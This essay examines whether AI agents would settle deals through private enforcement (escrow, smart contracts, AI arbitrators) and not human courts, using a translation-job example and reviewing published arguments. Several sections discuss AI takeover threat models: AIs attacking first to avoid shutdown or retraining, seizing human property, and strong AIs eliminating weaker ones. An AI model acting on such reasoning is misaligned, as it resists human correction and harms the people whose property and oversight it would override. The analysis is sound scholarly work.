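# Would Advanced AI Agents Bypass Human Courts?

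## What courts do, and what bypassing them would mean

AI agents are AI systems that can pursue a goal over many steps, including making deals and payments, with little human supervision. Businesses have begun to let them buy services and accept terms on their own. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (2026), which announces an open standard for attaching legal terms to such deals, repeats a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2028 AI agents will act as intermediaries in 90% of purchases between businesses, worth more than $15 trillion. The forecast is uncertain and the association has a standard to promote, but even a small fraction of those purchases would mean a great many contracts that no person has read.

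A trader who already has the other side's money or goods has a reason to break the deal. Human traders can turn to contract law and to courts that can order payment and send someone to collect it. AI agents could use the same courts, or they could use a parallel enforcement system, which is a set of rules, decision-makers and penalties that makes agents keep their deals without relying on a state's courts. Such a system might include cryptographic commitments, contracts enforced by code, and arbitration by AI models. Agents bypass courts when they settle their dealings in a parallel enforcement system instead, whether or not anyone breaks a law in doing so. A trade association that expels members who cheat already does something similar. Scholars call this private ordering, meaning rules and penalties that a trading group makes and applies for itself.

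### A translation job and six jobs for a court

Suppose a retailer runs agent A and a translation business runs agent B. Agent A hires agent B to translate 10,000 product descriptions for $5,000, and the agreement requires the translations to be "accurate and natural". An ordinary program can count the translations and check that they arrived on time, but it can't judge their quality. An AI model could offer an opinion, but the parties would need to agree on whose model to use and whether its opinion binds them.

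If the two sides went to court, the judge would first have to establish the facts, which may be hard when AI agents are involved. Wagner and Mushahwar, in *Who Said ‘Buy’?* (2026), imagine a consumer who asks an AI assistant for the best deal on running shoes, receives a pair she would never have chosen, and disputes the charge. Records show that the payment went through, but nobody may be able to prove what she authorised the assistant to do.

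Once the facts are settled, the court interprets the contract's terms and fills any gaps in them. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) describes a provider whose update makes a customer's agent slower or less accurate. Even if the contract doesn't mention updates, the customer can argue that the provider breached a general duty of good faith. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) warns providers that gap-filling and implied warranties may make them responsible for agent actions that no clause covers.

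After finding fault, a court chooses a remedy. It can order a refund or damages, or let one side withdraw from the contract, and this choice can matter more than the finding of fault. Mayer Brown gives the example of an agent that is supposed to buy 10 chairs but gets stuck in a loop and buys a chair 1,000 times. The customer will want to show gross negligence, because that may lift the contract's cap on damages. If the loser ignores an order to pay, the court can enforce it, if necessary by taking the money from the loser's bank account.

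The last job benefits people outside the dispute. People with a similar dispute can read a published ruling to see how theirs would probably end, and many will then settle without a hearing. Private judges are paid by the two parties and not by these outsiders, so they have little reason to write public rulings. A system that did every other job well could still have too few rules that outsiders can read.

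The translation job can fail in ways that call on each of these jobs:

| What goes wrong | What a court would have to do |
|---|---|
| Agent B delivers 9,200 descriptions and bills for 10,000 | Establish the facts, here by counting |
| The retailer denies that the files arrived, and agent B's log shows that they did | Establish the facts from records that one side controls |
| Every word is correct, but the text reads like a customs form | Interpret the word "natural" |
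| 300 of the originals state the wrong voltage, and agent B copies the error | Fill a gap, since the agreement is silent on mistakes in the source |
| 400 translations are wrong, and customers have returned goods because of them | Choose a remedy: $200 for the bad descriptions, a fresh translation, or the cost of the returns |
| The translation business has the money and refuses to give any back | Compel payment |
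| Thousands of other agents use the phrase "accurate and natural" and quarrel over it | Leave a public precedent |

Only the miscount is clearly something a simple program could resolve. But it would be a mistake to compare every private alternative with a court that does all of this perfectly. If the retailer's claim is for the $200, it will probably write the money off, because a lawsuit would cost far more. Without a parallel enforcement system, small deals would often not be enforced at all.

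### The tools that agents might use instead

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers share) that holds assets and moves them when coded conditions are met. The American Arbitration Association's *Smart Contracts* (2026) explains that, despite the name, the program is in many cases not the full legal agreement, and that parties may pair it with a written one that sets out their rights in ordinary language. For the translation job, the coded condition might be "10,000 non-empty files by Friday". The program's great appeal is that it pays without anyone's cooperation, but it would also pay for 10,000 files of gibberish. Once the network confirms a transfer, the parties can rarely undo it.

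Escrow is money that a third party or a program holds until the parties meet the terms of the deal. The retailer would deposit $5,000 before agent B starts work. The deposit shows that the money exists and prevents the translation business from disappearing with it. This solves the problem of collecting payment, but not of deciding when to release it. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* guidance lists escrow as one option among several. Another is a trusted intermediary that compares promise with delivery before or around settlement. The guidance recommends this for large numbers of low-value deals where a later dispute would cost too much.

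A bond is an asset that a party deposits in advance and loses if found in breach. Escrow puts only the price at stake, whereas a bond can cover more. If the 400 bad descriptions cost the retailer $1,500 in returned goods, a $200 refund covers only part of the loss, and a $2,000 bond from the translation business would cover the rest. The business must have $2,000 to spare, and it must trust whoever decides whether it is in breach, because it would lose the bond even if the finding were mistaken.

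An oracle is a source that supplies a smart contract with facts about the world outside the blockchain. The American Arbitration Association gives the example of flight-delay insurance, where a data provider reports that the plane was late and the program pays the passenger. If the report is wrong or someone has tampered with it, the program still runs as written and produces an unfair result. An oracle could confirm that agent B uploaded its files, but if it reported whether the translations were "natural", it would be giving a verdict, which is an arbitrator's job.

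In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. In AI-run arbitration, that decision-maker is an AI model. Some designs combine automated and human decisions. A draft specification called Agent Legal Context lets a vendor use pre-defined rules to settle disputes below a stated threshold, such as $1,000, and requires a route to a human-mediated process for anything larger. At that threshold, the $200 refund would be handled automatically, while a dispute over the whole $5,000 could go to people.

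### Who can sue, and whom

Neither agent could take the dispute to court itself, because AI agents today lack legal standing, the right to bring a case in one's own name. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a future in which an agent sues for a refund after paying for market data it never received. In a footnote, Kolt acknowledges that agents lack both legal personhood and standing, and suggests that an agent might get around this by hiring a human through a site such as Rent-A-Human.

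English law starts from the same point. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that AI has no legal personality and can neither owe duties nor incur liability, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports. Some American states have written the rule into statute. The law in *Idaho Legislation* denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, and appears in the chapter on who may be a party to a lawsuit. Idaho passed its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. The European Union has withdrawn its proposal for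 "electronic personhood", according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026).

A related difficulty is that an AI agent may be unable to own property. A US appeals court ruled in 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. One of its reasons, according to Skadden's *Appellate Court Affirms Human Authorship Requirement for Copyrighting AI-Generated Works* (2025), was that the statute presupposes an author who can hold property, which a machine cannot. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, as Hiltzik (2026) recounts in *In two new court cases, judges find that AI does not have human intelligence*. The ruling concerned copyright, so it does not settle who owns the contents of a digital wallet, but its reasoning is hard to reconcile with the idea that agent B owns the $5,000 it receives. An agent with the key to a wallet can move the money, but the money legally belongs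 to someone else. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) concludes that under existing US law such wallets cannot bear legal responsibility when something goes wrong.

So the retailer would sue the translation business. The contract can be valid even though no human looked at it, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for US states, allows electronic agents to form contracts with each other. The word "agent" is unhelpful here because in law it means a person who acts for another person. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, who drafted the leading American restatement of agency law. DeMott treats an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Mik agrees, and doubts that courts need to borrow much from agency law, because if an AI agent is a tool,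 its user is responsible for it.

This works only while someone can find the user. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents that outlive their creators or have no identifiable owner, and points to maritime law, which lets authorities arrest a ship and claimants sue the ship itself. Some scholars would give AI systems their own legal status. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that this would let them sign contracts, own property and appear in court. For now, if agent B had no owner, the retailer would have nobody to sue.

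### Three outcomes, none of them expropriation

Many private systems rely on courts. The Legal Context Protocol, for example, turns the exact terms of a deal into a cryptographic fingerprint and ties that fingerprint to the payment, so that either side can later prove which terms applied. The American Arbitration Association says the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". For enforcement, the protocol's documentation relies on the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts in over 170 countries enforce arbitration awards. Even a much more ambitious design can keep this link to the courts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes software counterparts to police, courts and regulators, which could narrow or revoke an agent's authority within the system, while a responsible person remains legally accountable.

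A private system replaces courts when its own penalties are enough. If the translation business's bond sits in a smart contract and an AI arbitrator finds a breach, the program pays the retailer and other agents stop hiring agent B, all without a judge. *Privatizing the Adjudication of Disputes* argues that human commerce could come close to this without any new technology if government courts refused to overrule binding arbitration agreements. That may be too optimistic, because a winner whose opponent will not pay still needs someone to collect. Bonds and escrow could make a difference at that stage.

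The most far-reaching possibility is that human laws remain unchanged and the courts stay open, but the valuable trades and assets are where court judgments have no effect. Kolt uses an old distinction between "law in books" and "law in action", and the worry is that the gap between them would become very wide.

Bypassing courts is different from expropriation, which means taking property from its owner without consent or compensation. Nobody loses anything when the protocol records the terms of a deal, and if the translation business forfeits its bond, it does so under a rule it accepted beforehand. People could keep their houses and shares even if human law lost its power. The distinction is less clear for court judgments. A judgment for $5,000 is an asset, so if nobody can collect on it, its holder is poorer even though no one has seized anything.

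### Two questions

Would advanced AI agents stop using human courts? If they did, would human law go unenforced and lose its importance, even if nobody seized human property?

A yes to the first question does not imply a yes to the second. Much of what law does has nothing to do with bargains between agents. Suppose agent B mistranslates a label, and a shopper plugs in a kettle at the wrong voltage and burns her hand. She never agreed to any smart contract or arbitrator, and no arrangement between the two businesses can take away her claim. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes a California rule, in force since January 2026, that would also stop the defendant from arguing that the AI acted by itself. The rule bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system. Companies already settle a great deal out of court, and contract law remains relevant when they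 do. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects many AI vendors and their customers to keep settling their main liability questions by negotiation, and those negotiations produce contracts that a court can enforce.

A yes to the first question supports a yes to the second only with further premises, such as that enough wealth would move beyond the reach of court orders, or that the people behind the agents would become impossible to find. Human law could also lose its force while agents still used the courts every day. Kolt raises the possibility that AI systems will write and apply legal rules themselves, and change them too fast for people to know what the law is at a given time.

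## The case that AI agents would stay within human law

Writers who expect advanced AI agents to keep to human law mostly appeal to the agents' self-interest, which doesn't depend on the agents being fond of people. An agent with almost any goal can get more of what it wants by trading, and human law already makes trade fairly safe. Most versions of this argument began as answers to a fear of violence, so they support only limited conclusions about courts.

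### A country to retire in

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, argues that people should care less about what future robots want and more about whether the robots obey a law that both sides accept. Hanson, an economist, had just attended a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that robots must have the right values. He asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. Most would look for a place where they could earn a living, buy good things cheaply and not fear robbery, rather than look up how its residents answer survey questions. Someone choosing a country to retire in worries less about jobs but just as much about robbery. Hanson thinks people will be in this position once robots are vastly more capable than humans, because people will have little to sell and will live on what they own.

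Shared law has a practical advantage over shared values, because nobody has to work out which values are right or check that a machine holds them. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson points out that people already use trade, contracts and treaties to live peacefully with strangers. The strangers need only be similar enough to use the same methods.

Hanson's readers asked why robots wouldn't simply exterminate everyone. He replied in *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers* by quoting his 1994 essay about uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers. Short people could perhaps kill all the tall people tonight if they organised themselves, but they don't, partly because another group might be next and partly because they have tall friends. Workers could likewise kill the retired. Hanson thinks a first round of killing or robbery would be hard to organise and would make the next round easier,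 so even the winners would have more to fear afterwards.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks whether what stops a majority from robbing a minority today would restrain any agent or only those with human traits such as empathy. Fear of being robbed next should restrain any agent that plans ahead. But retired people also have children who love them, so their safety is weak evidence of how robots would treat idle humans.

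### From one fight to thousands of small trades

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from a bleaker position. They consider AIs of roughly human ability whose goals partly conflict with those of people. The company that owns such an AI has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the law backs the company. The AI therefore has good reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein give the two sides these payoffs:

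| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AIs do better by attacking, whatever humans do. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans don't. Humans face the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000.

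Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that humans and AIs could make deals small enough for a court to enforce. For instance, an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing power it needs. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left to hear the case if an AI broke the treaty by destroying humanity.

Each of these small trades is a prisoner's dilemma when nobody can enforce it. Honest trade is worth 3 points to each side. A buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with 0, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. An enforceable contract cuts the cheat's payoff from 5 to 2, which makes it better to deliver and pay. A successful attack is worth 5,000 points but ends all trade, while honest traders can keep trading and would each have 5,001 points after 1,667 trades.

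This arithmetic leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally just require more rounds, but that is true only if the traders are very patient. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000 in total, which is less than a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein also accept that their argument fails if humans have nothing to offer. They think that could take a long time to happen, because AI labour may become so valuable that AIs would gain by leaving less valuable work to people, even if AIs did everything better.

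Salib and Goldstein count reputation as a possible extra benefit of repeated deals, but their description of present law suggests that trading partners' good reputations couldn't replace legal rights for AIs. An AI's owner can forbid its deals, keep whatever it earns, or delete it. Even a customer who always pays can't protect the AI from its owner.

Even if AIs had legal rights, peace would depend on what each side expected. In the full game of repeated trade, an AI that expects humans to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, and humans who expect an AI to attack face the same payoffs. Both peace and war can therefore sustain themselves. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law could help by serving as a focal point, an arrangement that many parties settle on because each expects the others to do so.

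### The fear of being next

Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights* rests entirely on focal points. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. Like Salib and Goldstein, he would let AIs own property, but his argument, unlike theirs, doesn't depend on human labour staying valuable. He thinks AIs would leave people's property alone even if people did nothing but live off it.

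Assadi's main example is Alaska, which holds roughly $1 trillion of wealth, not counting federal property. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and would easily win a war over it. Affection for Alaskans explains some of their restraint, but Assadi thinks the bigger reason is that seizing Alaskans' wealth would destroy everyone's trust in property. Other Americans would wonder whether they were next, and would work and invest less.

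Assadi cites the Bolsheviks, who took over industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921, to show how much damage seizing property can do. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he told Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures account for only part of the collapse. The Bolsheviks were also taking property from the people who ran the farms and factories, whereas the humans in Assadi's scenario would run nothing.

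Assadi's argument can be written as an inequality. An AI should join in seizing human property only if

G > p × L + C

Here G is the AI's share of what the robbers take, and L is the wealth it would lose if others later turned on it. The seizure raises the chance of that by p. C covers every other cost, such as damage from fighting or higher wages for nervous workers. Assadi gives no figures and says only that the cost of switching to another focal point must exceed the benefit. Suppose, though, that an AI owns $100 and would gain $5 from the robbery:

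| What the AI expects | Expected loss from being next | Other costs | Does seizure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robbery adds 10 percentage points to its own risk | $10 | $0 | No |
| The robbers will almost certainly stop at humans, so the added risk is 1 point | $1 | $0 | Yes |
| It will always be among the strongest, so it runs no added risk | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| It runs no added risk, but frightened weaker AIs will demand higher wages | $0 | $8 | No |

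With these stakes, an added risk of more than five percentage points would deter the AI. If AIs grew much richer and had less to gain from taking human property, a smaller added risk would deter them. For example, an AI that stood to gain only $1 would hold back if the robbery added more than one percentage point to its risk.

Filan doubted that the risk would be large even for weak AIs. He said he is in much the same position as an Alaskan, so an attack on Alaska should worry him. But if humans produce nothing and AIs do all the useful work, the AIs can cut out the humans without doing the same to any AIs. The second row of the table describes this case.

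Assadi replied that AIs won't stay useful forever either. He imagined three kinds of AI, ranked from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. If the AIs rob humans for being useless, the A AIs will foresee the same fate for themselves, because progress will one day leave them with nothing to sell and they will be living on their savings as the humans were. The B AIs can expect the same later. A rule that allows the robbery of anyone who has stopped working is therefore bad for everyone who expects to stop.

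The reply is good, but it depends on the A AIs becoming obsolete, and they might upgrade themselves instead. Assadi asked why humans couldn't do the same, and Filan answered that engineers could design AIs to be easy to upgrade, while nobody designed the human brain. If Filan is right, an AI could reasonably expect to avoid the humans' fate, so it would fear being next less.

The C AIs might have no such fear. Assadi relied on the threat of something like a general strike to deter them. In Filan's example, the strongest AIs make up 60% of the workforce and weaker ones the other 40%. After seeing humans robbed, the weaker AIs might refuse to work for the same wages, and the strongest could lose more than they had gained. But the strongest could also kill the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the freed computers. Americans who conquered Alaska would get no comparable benefit. Assadi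 thought the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first, since computers are easier to break than land. Neither claimed to know how easy future computers would be to break.

Filan also applied the argument to humans, who may one day be at the mercy of AIs yet go on killing pigs without worrying about the example this sets. Assadi replied that animals don't respect one another's lives, and that most people have never thought about future AIs, whereas AIs will know that better ones are coming. The first reply is weaker because, as Filan noted, the fear of being next doesn't depend on how well the victim behaves.

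A few AIs might seize property even if almost all the others held back. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of starting, after which the others would have less reason to hold back. If two hundred AIs each had that chance independently, the chance that at least one would start would be about 63%. Assadi found the possibility somewhat concerning, and hoped that AIs would police one another to protect the system they all depended on.

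### Amazon and the ice cream seller

Assadi says his argument depends on two conditions. There must be many AIs, because a single AI that could do everything for itself would have nobody to fear. They must also be imperfect at coordinating, because if all AIs could act as one, they could divide up human wealth without needing property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but he thinks they will still hide things from one another and struggle to bind their future selves, even if they can inspect one another's workings.

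AIs must also become powerful slowly enough to build up property and trading partners inside the human system. The main threat to this is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. In a post last edited in January 2026, Assadi put the chance of one at 5–10%, but called the underlying data extremely noisy. His argument is much weaker if an explosion is likely. Assadi told Filan that he would put the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% even with AI property rights, and perhaps twice that without them.

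The case is harder to make if AIs coordinate far better than people, though not perfectly, because they might then respect property only among those who could keep up. Assadi answers by comparing people to a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon has software, corporate structures and legal devices that the man may never understand, yet it leaves his stock alone. People could likewise keep the kind of property they understand while AIs traded in ways people didn't understand. Assadi adds that both sides must have started out in the same system of property rights. He regards the British colonisation of Tasmania as the most plausible case of a total seizure that made sense for the conquerors. The two peoples had no common system, and the settlers found no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with.

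The comparison is only partly reassuring. If Amazon took the man's ice cream, he could call the police, whom Amazon doesn't control. His safety depends on a state that is stronger than Amazon, and people facing much more capable AIs might not have a state that is stronger than those AIs.

### What leaving would cost

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argues in the first essay of a series called *Classical Liberal AGI* that competition would keep AIs within human law. Humans currently have the computers, capital and physical labour that early advanced AIs will need. A group of AI-run firms could try to build its own civilisation in the desert, but it would grow faster by leasing car factories and buying electricity from people. An AI that left human society would therefore fall behind those that stayed and kept to human laws and contracts.

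AIs would still give something up by staying within human law. Patel estimates that an American with a six-figure salary gives up roughly 20% of it to support old people. Few such earners would give strangers that much voluntarily, but they pay because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. They might well leave if the rate were 99%. Patel thinks AIs would respond similarly, so his argument works only if human law doesn't burden them too heavily. He worries that a patchwork of state rules and open-ended liabilities could drive the fastest growth to a place with few controls.

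Human ownership of the factories also matters most at the beginning. Every factory that AIs buy or build for themselves reduces what they would lose by leaving the human legal system, so Patel's argument is strongest for the early years.

### Respecting property without using a court

An agent that would never steal may still not need a court. In the earlier example, an AI arbitrator awards the translation business's bond to the retailer, and both sides respect property throughout without going to court.

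Assadi's inequality is an argument against theft, but it gives the two businesses little reason to go to court rather than use the arbitrator. G is now the time and money they save by avoiding a lawsuit. The added risk p is close to zero, because both businesses accepted the arbitrator in advance and no observer has reason to fear for its own property.

Competition doesn't change this. An agent could lease a factory from people under an ordinary contract, pay its taxes and still settle its disputes with other agents privately. It would keep every advantage that Patel describes. If the private procedure were faster and about as reliable, the agent might outcompete those that went to court.

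Salib and Goldstein come closest to an argument about courts, because they propose giving AI agents the right to sue, which agents don't have today. But a right to use the courts isn't a reason to prefer them. They also treat all AIs as a single player, so their game contains no deals between AIs. They do say that traders are better off where contracts are "vigorously enforced" than where shirking is easy, but that would be a reason to choose a private system if it enforced contracts better than a court.

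Under their own payoffs for small trades, two AIs might sometimes manage without an enforcer. Without a contract, cheating an honest partner brings 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the partner never trades honestly with the cheat again, the cheat gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. Honesty is the better choice whenever the chance of another round is above 50%. This assumes that the victim can recognise the cheat, which may be hard when the cheat is software that anyone can copy and rename.

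To conclude that AI agents would use human courts, these writers must also assume that AIs would use the same law among themselves as with humans. Only Hanson states this assumption. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he writes that humans could have a long and prosperous future if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, but he doesn't argue that they would. In the 1994 passage in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he goes a little further and urges people to let uploads lend and sell to one another through the institutions they use with ordinary humans. This is advice about how to treat uploads, and it leaves open what uploads would choose.

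Assadi offers some indirect support. He expects AIs to spend years working inside human organisations, and thinks they will then be "stuck with the system of property rights that descends from human society". This is plausible for ownership, because a new system would need very many parties to accept it at once, and most of them would have something to lose. Changing where disputes are settled is far easier, because two agents can do it with one clause in their own contract and hardly anyone else has to agree.

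The premise is probably safest while people own the agents or are party to most deals, because one set of rules is then simpler to run than two. It becomes doubtful when agents deal mainly with one another, and none of these four arguments supports it in that case.

The gap matters for theft as well. Assadi's argument holds only while AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to another focal point. Agents that already had a private system would already have taken much of that loss. They could count on its rules to protect their property from one another, so they would have less to fear from robbing outsiders. In the first row of the table, a seizure adds ten points to an AI's own risk, and the AI loses more than it gains. If a private system cut those ten points to two, the expected loss would be $2 against a gain of $5, and the AI would do better to join in. People could therefore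 have a stake in where AIs settle disputes among themselves.

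## The case that AI agents would build enforcement of their own

AI agents could end up with a private enforcement system because they preferred one or because people built it for them. A government could make its courts cheaper and faster to attract agents, but that would do little if the agents preferred a private system for other reasons.

### Hens, mice and readable minds

In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to the argument that AIs will respect human property because they will need property rights themselves. They doubt that there will be several AIs. One might get far enough ahead to control the world, or several might merge or build a joint successor. There would then be no deals to enforce and no need for courts of any kind. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is hard to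 predict, so they also consider a world with many AIs.

Suppose two of those AIs agree to leave each other's things alone unless they first negotiate a trade. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the agreement needn't treat most of the Earth as human property if humans couldn't resist much. The logic is sound, since two parties can always leave out a third, but the premise that humans would be too weak to matter is doubtful. Assadi told Filan that weak groups have often made themselves hard to fight, as insurgents do. Filan added that the more valuable the AIs' property was, the more there would be for humans to wreck, though AIs might also be much better at guarding it.

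Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that robbed humans would not get a reputation as a thief among other AIs, because nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. The analogy shows that someone can be honest with some creatures and not with others, but it can't show that AIs would treat humans as the farmer treats the hen. Assadi cites AIs' fear of being robbed next, and also Katja Grace's point that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't talk to them. Ants could clean pipes if anyone could explain the job. Humans can talk to AIs, but talking only helps people who have something to sell, and Assadi wants his argument to work even when humans have nothing to sell.

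The hen analogy also has little to do with courts. Two farmers who both take eggs from hens will still sue each other over a fence, in a court run by other humans. AI agents would start out with courts run by humans, not by AIs, and the analogy doesn't explain why they would go to the trouble of replacing those courts.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare humans ruling advanced AIs to mice ruling people. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and require people to obey the mice, who make decisions by running over a board with options written on it. They predict that people would end up with nearly all the power, though they don't claim to know when or how. Assadi counters that the British Raj let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948, and that neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors took everything from the peoples they conquered. But those Indian families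 kept their lands under a government that the British controlled. The analogy may therefore be a better guide to who would make the rules than to who would own the land.

Yudkowsky and Soares's remaining step is technical and has the most to do with courts. AIs might inspect one another's minds to check for honesty, or redesign themselves to make their honesty easy to see. Two AIs might also oversee the building of a third that both trusted to represent them. Humans couldn't join in, because they couldn't design a trustworthy mind or tell which of the AIs' proposed designs would cheat them. If this is right, agents would have a reason to prefer their own arrangements even if human courts were free and instant.

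Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, that one party could hide a back door in the jointly built AI, and that less sophisticated parties might be unable to inspect it. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about humans, but the problem could affect weaker AIs too. The AIs that could trust one another might then be a small group that excludes most AIs as well as humans. Assadi's objections limit the AIs' advantage over humans but don't remove it.

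Even perfect inspection wouldn't end every dispute. In the translation job, agent A might inspect agent B's mind, find it entirely honest, and still think the product descriptions sound unnatural. Honest parties can disagree about what "natural" means, so they would still need someone to decide. The AI they had built together could do it, which would give them a private judge that no human could check.

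### Why people would build it for them

Companies already have reasons to build private enforcement for agents, whether or not the agents want it. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a blockchain-based economy in which agents hold assets and trade as equals with people. Xu argues that courts don't work for agents because nobody can sue an agent, compel it to testify, or punish it meaningfully except by shutting it down. Agents can't open bank accounts either, because banks require identity documents that software can't get. On a blockchain, any person or agent that generates a pair of cryptographic keys can start trading.

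In Xu's example, one agent hires another to run a computation and deposits the payment in a smart contract. The hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, and the contract checks the proof and releases the payment. Xu describes the smart contract as "the agreement, the escrow agent, and the court system." An agent could also put up its reputation as collateral, so that a default would make work harder to find.

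The translation business can sue and be sued in agent B's place, which weakens the point about standing. Xu knows that agents can rely on a human sponsor but objects to that dependence, because agents that need human intermediaries "remain tools rather than participants". This objection is a reason to build the system only if one wants agents to be more than tools. A retailer that wants its translations done doesn't have that aim, though it would have a practical problem if nobody could find agent B's owner.

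Cost is a better reason for agents to build their own enforcement. Xu notes that card processors charge a minimum of about $0.30 per payment, while an agent might pay $0.001 for one answer from an AI model, so the fee would be 300 times the price. This explains why agents need a cheaper way to pay, but not why they need their own way to settle disputes. An agent that gets a bad answer for a tenth of a cent can stop buying from that seller.

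A lawsuit makes sense only if its cost is less than the amount at stake multiplied by the chance of winning and collecting. Suppose the retailer puts that chance at 60% and can't recover its costs from the other side:

| What is in dispute | The most it is worth spending |
|---|---|
| One answer from an AI model, at $0.001 | $0.0006 |
| 400 bad translations, at $200 | $120 |
| Customers' returns, at $1,500 | $900 |
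| The whole translation job, at $5,000 | $3,000 |

If the fees and staff time for a lawsuit came to $1,000, only the dispute over the whole job would be worth taking to court. A private procedure that cost $5 would make the $200 claim worth pursuing too, but not the claim over the single answer. Private enforcement is therefore most useful for deals too large to write off but too small to sue over. Many countries also run small-claims courts with low fees for disputes of a few thousand dollars, which make some of these deals worth suing over.

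Delay matters mainly because it makes collecting less likely. If a judgment took six months and the retailer could otherwise earn 10% a year on its money, waiting for $5,000 would cost it only about $250. But Xu expects millions of agents to appear, trade and vanish within seconds, so by the time of the judgment there may be nobody left to collect from. Collecting is also harder across borders. A retailer in Ohio that wins against a business in Portugal may have to ask a Portuguese court to enforce the judgment, whereas a smart contract that already holds the money pays out the same way wherever the two sides are.

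Developers have begun to sell this convenience. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, describes payment protocols with built-in escrow. One of them, Virtuals Protocol's ACP, adds an evaluator agent that judges the work before the escrow releases payment. In the translation job, the evaluator could read the descriptions and give an opinion on whether they were natural. The survey also lists ways to corrupt the evaluator, such as the seller bribing it or secretly owning it. EigenCloud's *MoltCourt*, a post promoting a court for agents, compares the product to the law Mediterranean merchants made for themselves because existing courts were too slow.

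Some of the people who design these systems want to keep a role for human law. Xu recommends that human sponsors carry the liability at first, with insurance and staked assets gradually taking over, and wants critical infrastructure to stay under human jurisdiction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends smart contracts so that agents can make binding promises, but also advises businesses to name arbitrators and set cancellation periods for high-value deals. It concedes that these safeguards would work "only at human speed". A company following this advice would let code handle routine payments and keep people available to deal with expensive mistakes.

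### An escrow proposal on Moltbook

On 7 February 2026, an agent on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, proposed something close to Xu's system. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the post, titled "Agent Escrow Protocol—When Agents Need to Sue Each Other". The agent asked what happens when agent A pays agent B and B never delivers. It claimed to have built "the first complete legal system for autonomous AI agents". One smart contract would hold the payment, and arbitrators who had staked collateral would settle disputes and could split the money between the two sides. Another program would cap each agent's spending, so that nobody could trick an agent into emptying its wallet.

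The escrow post was almost certainly a contest entry, which is a simpler explanation than an agent noticing that it needs courts and inventing one. Circle, the company behind the digital currency USDC, was running a contest on Moltbook that week. Circle's *OpenClaw USDC Hackathon on Moltbook* (2026) offered $30,000 in prizes for projects in categories that included commerce between agents and novel smart contracts. Agents had to enter by 8 February in the forum's USDC section. The escrow post appeared in that section the day before the deadline, used USDC, and included the words "I am submitting".

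Circle's *Altruist and Adversary* (2026) reports that the company also wrote an instruction file that taught agents to submit projects and vote in the contest, which drew 204 submissions. Two days before the agent's post, Abbababa's *Dispatches from Moltbook* (2026) had already advertised an escrow service to agents on the forum, with the slogan "No humans. No custodians."

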